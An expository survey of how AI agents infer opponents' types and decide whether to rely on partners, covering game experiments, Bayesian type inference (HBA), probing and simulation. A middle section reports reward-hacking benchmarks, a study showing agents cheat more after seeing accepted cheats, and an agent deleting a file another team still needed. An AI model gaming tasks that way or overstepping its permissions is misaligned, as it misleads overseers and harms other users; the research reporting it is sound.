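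Kim acknowledges that the results could depend on the prompt's wording, including that phrase, the required answer format and the instruction to "take a deep breath". The results section also describes the opponents as "advanced AI models", although the word "advanced" does not appear in the prompts that Kim prints. If the models saw that word, the prompt itself gave them a reason to expect strong play.

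A model that assumed AI players reason one step further than humans would lower its guess from about 22 to 14.8, and assuming two further steps would lower it to 9.9. Several models in the graded group come close to these figures, with medians of 14.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 15 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 12 models in the first group go straight to 0, which suggests that when the players are described as AI, these models give the equilibrium answer instead of predicting what the players will do.

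### How models reason about opponents in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave models a record of moves but no label, whereas models in the two-thirds game have only a label. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In six of them, models from OpenAI and Google played against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat. A player earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. The models were small and included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

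The prompt for each move contained the rules, the chance that the match would end and the moves so far against the current opponent. Each model explained its choice before making it, which produced 31,949 explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a random tenth of these for mentions of the time horizon and hypotheses about the opponent's type. They report that the models reasoned about both. In many cases the models, especially Gemini, worked out which classic strategy they were facing and adjusted to it, according to the report.

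The classes in these explanations are strategies, such as reciprocating or always defecting, and a model assigns an opponent to one after seeing its moves. A model could also start from a label, such as the opponent's developer, and revise its forecast as the opponent plays.

One explanation that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote shows how a model can misread such a record. Gemini was playing against Generous Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating, then copies its opponent's last move, except that it forgives one defection in ten. After three rounds, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, judged it likely to defect again and chose to defect. Since Generous Tit for Tat cooperates first, its defections must have come in the second and third rounds, copying Gemini's own defections in the first two. Gemini may have forecast the next move correctly, but it treated the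 two defections as a fact about the opponent when they were a response to its own moves. The orchestrator that pooled audited and unaudited jobs made a similar mistake when it failed to see that its audits caused the good work.

Explanations written alongside a move do not prove that the stated reasoning produced the move. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) instead examines the choices themselves, comparing programs that describe how people and language models play repeated games. Both programs it discusses combine learning from payoffs with a model of the opponent.

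In the last tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros matched OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with each other and with two simple programs. Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% in the ordinary tournament with the same 10% chance of ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more because it realized that its opponents were not simple automatons, which would mean it classified them as AI. But the change in opponents is a simpler explanation. This tournament left out several strategies that defect early or regularly, and the other two language models cooperated about 96% of the time, so a player that merely answers cooperation with cooperation would also have cooperated more.

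Knowing only that an opponent is an AI model can be of little help in predicting its moves. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini on 95.7%. An opponent that met them equally often and treated them as one class would forecast a 49% cooperation rate for both, about 47 points off for each.

Presuming rationality would also have failed here, because it predicts that both would defect. More generally, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. The studies it covers mostly used models without reasoning extensions or tools, so newer agents may behave more rationally.

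### From a forecast to an action

The remaining condition, that the agent best-responds to its forecast, fails in some of these results regardless of the forecast. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median guess of 50 would be right only if the other players averaged 75, and random guessing averages only 50.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation is similar. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts an average of 1.33 rounds. Even against Grim Trigger, which responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match, always cooperating earns an expected 3 × 1.33 = 4 points, while always defecting earns 5.33, with 5 from the first round and an average of 0.33 from later ones. The prompt told the model to maximize its score, so either it did not do the calculation or it had a tendency to cooperate that the instruction did not override. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*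 (2026) reports a related failure in models from the Qwen 2.5 family. In games of several rounds, the models ignored how close they were to the end and did not defect in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested how well six models respond to a rock-paper-scissors opponent that follows a fixed rule. Beating scissors with rock earned 4 points, any other win earned 3, and a tie earned 2. The two players' scores in each round added up to 4. A player who chooses paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even on average against any opponent.

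One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its previous one. The models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead of it, and human players 2.0 ahead. Another bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its previous one beats. Humans finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, but the models finished 6.4 behind and scored 15.6 fewer points than it did. The bot did not adapt to the models, yet they did worse than the security level that random play would have given them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 7 wins ahead of the first bot and more than 20 behind the second.

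These scores do not show whether the models failed to recognize the bot's rule or recognized it and chose badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) investigates this by examining the models' internal activity. In one experiment, a model sees up to 30 rounds of a game with random payoffs, played by two players with fixed mixed strategies, and then chooses the next action. The researchers record this activity as the model chooses and look for information about the opponent's strategy in it. The paper attributes poor play to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. A broken link between observations and beliefs would leave an agent uncalibrated, and one between beliefs and actions would stop it from best-responding to a correct forecast.

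Researchers could investigate the same question using Kim's data, without access to a model's internals. Kim has published the reasoning behind every guess, so they could extract the expected average stated in that reasoning and check whether the guess was two-thirds of that average.

### Naming the opponent

The label "other AI models" is very broad, and a more demanding test would name the opponents. An experimenter could tell GPT-5 that it is playing the two-thirds game against a large group of copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then of Claude 3 Haiku, then of o1. Based on the mean guesses in Kim's appendix, the best answers would be about 31, 23 and 0. An agent that treats all AI models as one class would give the same answer each time. If GPT-5 gave different answers, the experimenter would still need to find out whether the differences came from information about how those models play or from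 assumptions based on their age and reputation.

A name alone might not give a model enough information, so the experimenter should also run a version that includes each opponent's past guesses. If the model still gave the same answer for all three opponents, a lack of information could not be the reason.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares methods for selecting which model to send into a game. Some of these selectors learn the opponent's identity and others do not. If two selectors differed only in this, the difference between their payoffs would measure the value of knowing the opponent's identity. For a selector that knows only the average opponent, that difference is its misprediction loss.

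### How much one label can cover

The value of telling AI systems apart depends on how much they differ. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models. It measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site East Money (东方财富网), also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

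Suppose an orchestrator in the reliance game meets these five models equally often, and each one delivers whenever it does not cheat. On average, the models deliver 74.7% of the time, just below the 75% at which relying becomes worthwhile. A coarse agent that puts all five in one class therefore declines them all, including the one that delivers 99.2% of the time. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash in the class, the average would rise to about 84%, and the agent would rely on the other four, including Grok 4.7, which delivers less than half the time.

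Sorting by developer may or may not help. Gray Swan also gives 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. East Money reports 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 14.1% for Claude Opus 5.

| Class | Cheating rates | Average delivery | Coarse agent earns | Fine agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models from four developers | 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9%, 62.8% | 74.7% | 0 (declines all) | 0.50 |
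| The same without Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9% | 84.1% | 0.36 (relies on all) | 0.62 |
| Three Anthropic models | 4.1%, 4.1%, 14.1% | 92.6% | 0.70 (relies on all) | 0.70 |
| Three Google models | 8.0%, 18.6%, 62.8% | 70.2% | 0 (declines all) | 0.31 |

Treating the three Anthropic models as one class doesn't change the decision about any of them, since all three are above the threshold. Treating Google's models as one class excludes two good partners because of a third. Grouping them by generation would work better because, according to Faisal, the Gemini 4 models all cheated in less than 20% of runs.

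Models from the same developer don't necessarily play games similarly. Zheng and colleagues found that models from the same family had a recognizable style of play, but the same bot finished 5.7 wins ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and 20.3 ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

These numbers illustrate variety within a class and should not be used to decide which systems to trust. Cheating on a test task differs from cheating a partner, although some scenarios come close. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are also too imprecise to distinguish an average of 74.7% from the 75% threshold. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The choice of models matters even more. Adding four models (Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the two Claude Opus models and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated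 in 1.1% of runs) to the original five raises average delivery to 81.7%, and the coarse agent then relies on all nine.

Even a separate figure for each model can be too coarse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models and found that agents cheat much more after seeing others do it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty shared record, where the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

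In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If these agents were partners in the reliance game, the first group would deliver 56% of the time, which is below the threshold for relying on them, and the second would deliver 98% of the time, which is above it. A coarse agent that pooled the two groups would rely on everyone if fewer than about 55% of the agents had a cheating neighbor, and on no one if more did. Keeping a separate record for each model would not prevent this if copies of the same model were in both groups. The orchestrator would need to know which agents had seen a neighbor cheat.

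## Inferring an opponent's type from its moves

An orchestrator may not know whether a partner has seen others cheat, but it can learn from the partner's own work. If the partner does the first job badly, the orchestrator can move its forecast for that partner away from the class average. In a standard AI method for doing this, the agent lists several types that the partner might be, then revises its belief about the partner's type after every move.

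*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyzes a general form of the method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation is used in the planning step.

### How a belief over types works

The agent starts with a list of types. Each type is a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for every action the partner could take next. An expert can write these programs, or software can generate them from the rules of the game or from past records. The agent gives each type *θ* a prior probability *P*(*θ*), which is how likely it considers that type before seeing any moves.

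Once the partner has acted, the agent calculates how likely its moves were under each type. It multiplies together the probabilities that the type gave to the moves the partner actually made. If *L*(*H* | *θ*) is this likelihood for the history *H*, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief

Pr(*θ* | *H*) = *L*(*H* | *θ*) × *P*(*θ*) ÷ Σ *L*(*H* | *θ*′) × *P*(*θ*′),

where the sum runs over every type on the list.

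The agent then plans. It calculates the expected payoff of each of its own actions *a* as

*E*(*a*) = Σ Pr(*θ* | *H*) × Σ *π*(*b* | *H*, *θ*) × *Q*(*a*, *b*).

The outer sum runs over types and the inner sum over the partner's actions *b*. The term *π*(*b* | *H*, *θ*) is the probability that type *θ* chooses *b*, and *Q*(*a*, *b*) is the immediate payoff plus the expected payoff from the best play afterwards. To find *Q*, the agent works out how its belief would change after each possible move. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead, so in practice it has to stop early or examine only a sample.

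Suppose an orchestrator believes that 80% of the systems in a class are dependable and deliver on 90% of jobs, while the other 20% are careless and deliver on 40%. The class as a whole then delivers on 80% of jobs. In the reliance game, the orchestrator's belief about one partner and its expected payoff change as follows.

| Partner's record | Belief that it is dependable | Forecast of delivery | Expected payoff from relying once |
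|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | 80% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Delivered | 90% | 85% | 0.40 |
| Delivered twice | 95% | 88% | 0.51 |
| Delivered twice, then failed | 77% | 79% | 0.14 |
| Failed | 40% | 60% | −0.60 |

The last row comes from 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%. A failure on the first job lowers the forecast below the 75% threshold, whereas an agent that kept using the class average would continue to rely on this partner.

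Planning can also make it worthwhile to rely on a partner to learn about it. Suppose only 65% of the class are dependable, so the forecast chance that a job goes well is 72.5% and relying once loses 0.1 on average. If there are two jobs, the orchestrator can hand over the first, and then the second only if the first went well. The second job then adds 0.155 on average, for a total gain of 0.055. A coarse agent with the same forecast would decline both jobs.

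### When the belief becomes correct

Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner's type never changes, that type is on the list, and every type on the list has a positive prior.

The agent may still never learn which type it faces. Suppose two types cooperate as long as the agent does. When the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the agent defects once and the partner never cooperates again, an agent that began with equal priors assigns 83% probability to the second type. Further moves don't change this estimate because both types now always defect, but the agent still predicts those moves correctly.

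The guarantee fails when a partner changes type. If one type always delivers and the other always cheats, a partner that switches between them soon gives both types a likelihood of zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. With less extreme types, the forecast instead adjusts slowly. In the example above, if a dependable partner delivers on 18 of 20 jobs and then becomes careless, the orchestrator typically needs about 16 more jobs before its forecast falls below 75%, and it loses an average of 1.4 on each. A good record twice as long would roughly double the delay.

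Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities of the observed moves instead of multiplying them, so that one surprising move does not eliminate a type. This method can estimate how often a partner uses each type, but they prove it correct only if the types eventually stop randomizing and stop choosing the same actions as each other. Otherwise it can be wrong. For example, if a partner always plays A, and the list of possible types contains "always A" and "A or B with equal probability", the belief in the correct type settles at two-thirds.

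With several partners, the agent may also have to consider combinations of types. If two partners never have the same type, an agent that judges them separately cannot discover this. Albrecht and colleagues give a rule that lets the agent discover such patterns, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of partners.

### Why the prior keeps mattering

The agent's forecast for a new partner comes entirely from its prior. Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the prior has a lasting effect, using 78 repeated games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They gave the agent ten candidate types, always including the true one, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. The agent often learned the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20, but the prior still affected its long-run payoffs in matches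 of up to 10,000 rounds.

Different priors lead to different opening moves, and a partner that adapts will respond to those moves. By the time the agent knows the partner's type, the course of play may be hard to change. Priors that favored types the agent could do well against gave it consistently higher payoffs than equal priors. Priors that favored types likely to do well for themselves raised the partner's payoff and the two players' combined payoff. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior and sometimes increased it, since types that act alike at first may differ later.

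In the reliance game, a prior can matter forever, because an orchestrator that declines a partner from the start has nothing to update on.

### When the true type is missing

Unlike an ABEE agent, an HBA agent can learn to treat two members of a class differently. But a short list of types is also a coarse description. The dependable type in the example delivers on 90% of all jobs, regardless of their size or whether they are audited. Similarly, the coarse receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment could be deceived because they assumed a "human" type that lied equally often in every period.

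Updating also cannot add a type to the list. Suppose the orchestrator sees a public record in which a partner delivered on 700 of 1,000 jobs. Neither type fits this record well, but the dependable type fits better, so the orchestrator becomes practically certain that the partner is dependable. It forecasts a 90% delivery rate, relies on the partner and loses 0.2 per job. If the partner had delivered on 650 jobs, the orchestrator would have become just as certain that the partner was careless and forecast 40%.

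An agent that counted deliveries would forecast a 70% chance of delivery and decline. An ABEE forecast is right on average, but a forecast from a belief over types may not be, because updating changes only the weights on the types. If none of the types is correct, more data makes the agent more confident in the closest wrong one, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. One remedy is to add a type that learns, such as one whose delivery rate is the partner's observed rate so far.

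### Wrong types that are good enough

An agent can sometimes complete its task even when all the types it considers are wrong. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the agent has to choose the same side as its partner once. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers the types "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both are wrong, but both predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only type were "right, left, repeated", it would choose the wrong side every time while expecting to succeed.

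Albrecht and colleagues give a general condition for success by comparing the agent with an ideal version of itself that always knows its partner's type. The condition is that all situations can be sorted into groups, with finished tasks kept apart from unfinished ones, so that both versions have the same chance of moving from any situation in a group to each other group. Computer scientists call such a grouping a *probabilistic bisimulation*. If such a grouping exists, the agent is as likely as the ideal version to finish the task within any given number of steps.

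The types therefore need to be accurate only about the differences that affect progress on the task. Similarly, the coarse agent in the reliance game lost nothing by pooling partners that were all above the threshold. The condition covers whether and when the agent finishes, but not how much it earns along the way. An agent facing an unknown partner cannot check the condition, though a designer can check it for partners whose behavior is known, using existing software.

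### Testing the list during play

High confidence in a type means only that the other types on the list fit worse. To test a type, Albrecht and colleagues have the agent sample moves the type might have made at each point in the actual history. The agent scores the real and sampled moves by how well they fit the type's predictions. It samples many more sequences to learn how much these scores vary when the type is correct, and rejects the type if the real moves would be too unusual for that type. In the example with 700 deliveries, it would reject both types.

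Albrecht and colleagues ran the test in simulated matches of 10,000 rounds. When the players chose at random, with probabilities that changed each round, the test's accuracy was often nearly 100%. But it was poor at rejecting false types when its only score compared the overall frequency of each action with the predicted frequency. This was because all these players chose each action about equally often in the long run, even though they behaved differently in any given round. Adding scores for individual moves solved most of the problem.

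When partners reacted to the agent, the test often failed to reject a false type because the agent's moves had never triggered the behavior that would have shown the type was false. When the agent moved at random, the test rejected more false types, though it still missed many when the partners were small neural networks. An orchestrator that hands out only small jobs can likewise miss a partner that cheats on large ones, unless it can query the partner beforehand.

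An agent that rejects every type on its list can fall back on a strategy that guarantees its security level, or it can construct a new model of the opponent. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to construct one. The method starts with a diagram in which everything observable points directly to the opponent's action. After each move, the language model proposes an explanation, such as a belief the opponent may hold, and adds it to the diagram as an intermediate step. The system keeps the explanations that recur most often and predicts the next move by working through the diagram.

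Cao and colleagues report that this method outperformed other ways of prompting language models to reason about opponents. It does not depend on a fixed list, but it ranks explanations by how often the model has proposed them, so it could keep a plausible but false explanation because the model proposes it repeatedly.

### Whether language models fail to infer or fail to act

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures both kinds of error in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers asked the models for their estimates of the opponent and also trained simple linear models, known as probes, to read such estimates from the language models' internal activity.

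In one set of 800 games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to infer from past moves which one it faced. For example, one type might play action A 28% of the time and the other 63%. For the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some errors are unavoidable because a short history may fit both types.

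The models also underweighted later evidence. In early rounds, Llama's internal estimates changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires. By the tenth round, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

In simpler games, where the model only had to estimate how often its opponent chose each action, most of the loss came from the model's choice of actions. A best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's play in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, but the overall loss was large. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and responding to the probe's estimate would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement.

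The same pattern appeared in best responses calculated from the models' written estimates, which suggests that it does not arise just because a probe can extract information that the model has no way of using. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

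The prompt asked models to answer with a single letter, so the results may understate what they can do when they reason at length. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

A model may not need to identify its opponent's type to respond well. The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where the probes were worst at identifying the type. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

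### Treating a belief as a label

Another way to separate inference from action is to let ordinary software do the inference. In *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate program updates a belief over six playing styles after each game and gives it to a language model. The model also receives an equilibrium strategy as a starting point and suggestions drawn from similar past situations. The paper tests this method in Leduc hold'em, Liar's Dice (a game of claims about hidden dice) and Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes).

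The program's belief about its opponent's type helped most in the game where it was most accurate. In Goofspiel, the program classified every opponent correctly within ten games, and removing the belief lowered its score by 0.97 points per game. Removing it lowered the score by 0.13 in Leduc and 0.06 in Liar's Dice.

In Leduc, the program misclassified a "maniac", which bets and bluffs far too much, as a merely loose and aggressive player. This did little harm because much the same play beats both, and the agent still won a lot. In Liar's Dice, the program misclassified a conservative player as a random one, and the agent earned less as a result.

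In one of the published hands, the language model wrongly treated the most likely opponent style as certain. The agent held a jack with a king on the table, a hand with which the equilibrium strategy bets only 0.7% of the time. The program assigned a probability of 17.6% to a "nit", a very cautious player that folds too often, and 17.3% to a tight but aggressive player. Both are close to the 16.7% that each of the six styles would get with no information about the opponent. The language model nevertheless reasoned that it was facing a nit, bet 4 chips as a bluff and won the hand. The log's file name suggests that the opponent was actually the tight, aggressive player. HBA would have weighed the bet against all six styles.

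### Opponents that change

To react to changes in an opponent's style, Chen and colleagues give 85% of the weight to a belief based on all past games and 15% to one based on the last ten. The last ten games can therefore change which style seems most likely only when the full record doesn't strongly favor one. If the full record pointed entirely to the old style and the last ten games entirely to a new one, the combined belief would still put 85% on the old style.

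They tested this by changing the opponent's style at game 20 of 40. The table gives total payoffs before and after the change for SAGE, for a version that updates by Bayes' rule without the extra weight on recent games, and for the equilibrium strategy alone.

| Game | SAGE | Bayes version | Equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | +4, then +19 | −24, then +17 | −5, then +15 |
| Liar's Dice | +10, then +24 | +16, then +10 | +18, then +24 |
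| Goofspiel | +62, then +236 | +11, then +46 | +15, then +92 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the Bayes version adapts less well than SAGE. The Goofspiel results support this best, although SAGE was already well ahead before the change. In Leduc, nearly all the difference arose before the change, so it is weak evidence about adaptation. The Liar's Dice totals correspond to 57 wins in 80 games for SAGE, 53 for the Bayes version and 61 for the equilibrium strategy, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

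Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, measured reactions to a change more directly by switching the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to their results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover and humans took 5.4, but according to the introduction, the models adapted more slowly than humans. Only ten people took part.

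The payoffs in the table are also hard to reconcile with the rules. After a change, the model cooperated on 66.8% of its moves and averaged 4.01. A player that cooperates this often can average at most about 3.66, even against a partner that always cooperates, so the two figures are inconsistent if they cover the same rounds.

Recovery is also an ambiguous measure. When opponents switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly rose again. Against an opponent that now always defects, that rise would lower the model's payoff. Singh and colleagues' results therefore do not establish whether language models are slow to notice a change.

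An experimenter could test whether a model is slow to detect an opponent's switch or slow to act on it by asking the model to forecast the opponent's move before every round. The number of rounds until the forecast changes would show how quickly the model detects the switch. Any further delay before its play changes would be a failure to act on the new forecast.

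## What probing an AI opponent can and cannot reveal

An agent that learns only from a partner's moves takes losses from its mistakes while it learns. In the reliance game, the orchestrator loses 3 for each failure. Probing could supply the same information before the orchestrator hands over a real job. This weakens the main argument for coarse classes, which is that an agent seldom has enough evidence about each opponent. An AI system can do several hundred trial jobs in an afternoon, which few human contractors would agree to do, and the behavior of one copy is evidence about every other copy.

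### What a query costs

To estimate how often a system takes some action, an orchestrator can query it repeatedly and count. For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05²

independent queries, where *p* is the true rate. The number peaks at 385, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 246 when *p* is 80%. The queries have to be independent. A system that always gives the same answer to the same prompt provides one observation, however often the orchestrator repeats the prompt.

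In the class where 80% of systems always deliver and 20% always cheat, a fine agent earns 0.6 more per encounter than a coarse one. The table compares this gain with the cost of 385 queries. Both are measured in units where a delivered job is worth 1.

| Cost of one query | Cost of 385 queries | Encounters needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.385 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3.85 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 65 |

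Most decisions need far fewer queries. In this class, one is enough if the orchestrator knows that each member always behaves the same way. Suppose instead that 80% of the systems in a class complete 90% of their jobs and the rest complete 40%. If the orchestrator gives each system ten trial jobs and relies on those that complete at least seven, it accepts 98.7% of the dependable systems and 5.5% of the careless ones. Before any deduction for the trials, it earns 0.46 per encounter, compared with 0.20 for a coarse agent and 0.48 for a fine one.

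High precision matters least where it is hardest to get. Estimating a delivery rate near 75% to within 1 percentage point takes about 7,200 queries, but an orchestrator that wrongly declines a partner with a 76% rate gives up only 0.04 per encounter.

### Identifying the model

An orchestrator can avoid most of these queries by finding out which model a system runs on and using existing records for that model. It can't always rely on the vendor's label, though. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model behind a service may differ from the advertised one.

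Meng and colleagues ask a system for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct, in a single response. Language models differ in which numbers they favor and in how each number relates to the ones before it. The researchers collected 5,036 responses from 51 models and trained a classifier on about 70% of them. On responses held back for testing, it identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one response and 97.1% of the time from four. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, reached 91.3% from one response, so identification does not depend on an elaborate classifier.

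One query can therefore replace 385 queries if someone has already measured the model's behavior. But the classifier can only choose among 51 models, so it would assign any other model to one of them. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), identifying a model from its outputs alone is less reliable than using its weights, because outputs vary more from run to run.

### Looking up past play

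An agent benefits from records of an opponent's earlier moves only if it consults them and responds well. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models played four number-choosing games against level-k opponents, from level 0 (no reasoning about others) to level 9.

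In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other, the model could call a tool that returned 30 of the opponent's moves from games against other players. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with three amounts of random noise. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with the least noisy records.

| Game | Level described | 30 past moves available | Upper limit with neither |
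|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 10% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 11% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 10% |

The paper does not report how often the models called the tool. They must have called it frequently, because the prompt did not give the opponent's level, but the models' stated expectations followed that level closely except at the two extremes.

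The study also didn't test models with neither a description nor a record, so the last column gives a limit calculated from the design. Each level called for a different action and all levels were equally common, so a model that knew nothing about its opponent could be right at most one time in ten on average. (In the ring game, only nine levels counted.) Compared with this limit, the records clearly helped in the first two games.

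The records may have helped the models in the other two games too, despite the low scores. Zhang and Sarkar counted a move as correct if it was the best response to an opponent of that level playing ideally, but the records showed noisy play. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-1 opponent ideally bids 1, so the "correct" answer is 2. But under the formula that generated the records, this opponent bids 1 only 67% of the time and nearly always bids more otherwise. A bid of 3 then earns 8.1 on average, while a bid of 2 earns 7.4. The models were within one level of the scored answer in 77.5% to 89.5% of trials, which is consistent with their often bidding one higher for this reason.

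The discrepancy is larger in the Nash demand game, where two players claim shares of 20 and, if their claims total more than 20, the player who claimed less gets 80% of their demand. Against a level-1 opponent's recorded play, the "correct" demand of 18 earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.

One of the apparent errors in the modified 11–20 game was sensible. Players earn the number they choose, from 50 to 70, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's. Against level-9 opponents, the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although the answer scored as correct was 50. Choosing 70 guarantees a payoff of 70, while choosing 50 would have averaged about 68 against the recorded play. Comparing the models' payoffs with and without the tool would better show whether looking up an opponent's history helps.

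### Running a copy

An agent that has a copy of its opponent can run the copy to see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can pay to do this before acting. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble takes $150,000. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out which it will do.

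Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice walks away. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cooperates 93% of the time, while Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Blind trust earns her an average of

0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250.

Alice earns the same on average whether or not she simulates Bobble, because a simulation costs $7,000 and prevents an average loss of $7,000. Bobble must sometimes cheat in this equilibrium, since Alice would stop paying for simulations if it always cooperated. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the value of the information equals the cost of simulating.

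The same reasoning applies to the reliance game if partners can profit by cheating an orchestrator that trusts them without simulating them. When each simulation reduces the orchestrator's payoff by 0.3, partners cheat 10% of the time and the orchestrator earns 0.6 per encounter. When the reduction is 0.03, they cheat 1% of the time and the orchestrator earns 0.96. The orchestrator simulates equally often in both cases, because the partner's payoffs determine how often it must simulate to deter cheating. A second equilibrium remains, in which partners cheat and the orchestrator declines without simulating.

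Simulation helps both players when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulating takes few enough resources. In zero-sum games, it can help only the simulator. In some other games, it can hurt the simulator because it lets the simulated player commit credibly to an action. In one example, the simulated player has an action that is worse for it against any fixed choice by the simulator. But a simulator that predicts this action responds in a way the simulated player prefers, so the simulated player can gain 1 while the simulator loses 1.

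Simulation can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom protects a share of the profits with a password. If the other partner could simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the first partner would refuse to start the business.

These results assume that a simulation predicts the opponent's exact action, including any random choice. Running a copy of a language model usually gives only another random sample of its behavior. If a partner delivers on 80% of jobs and nobody can predict which ones will fail, a successful run by its copy does not show that the partner will succeed on the real job.

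### Reading the code

In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, players submit programs that can read each other's source code before acting. One such program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too.

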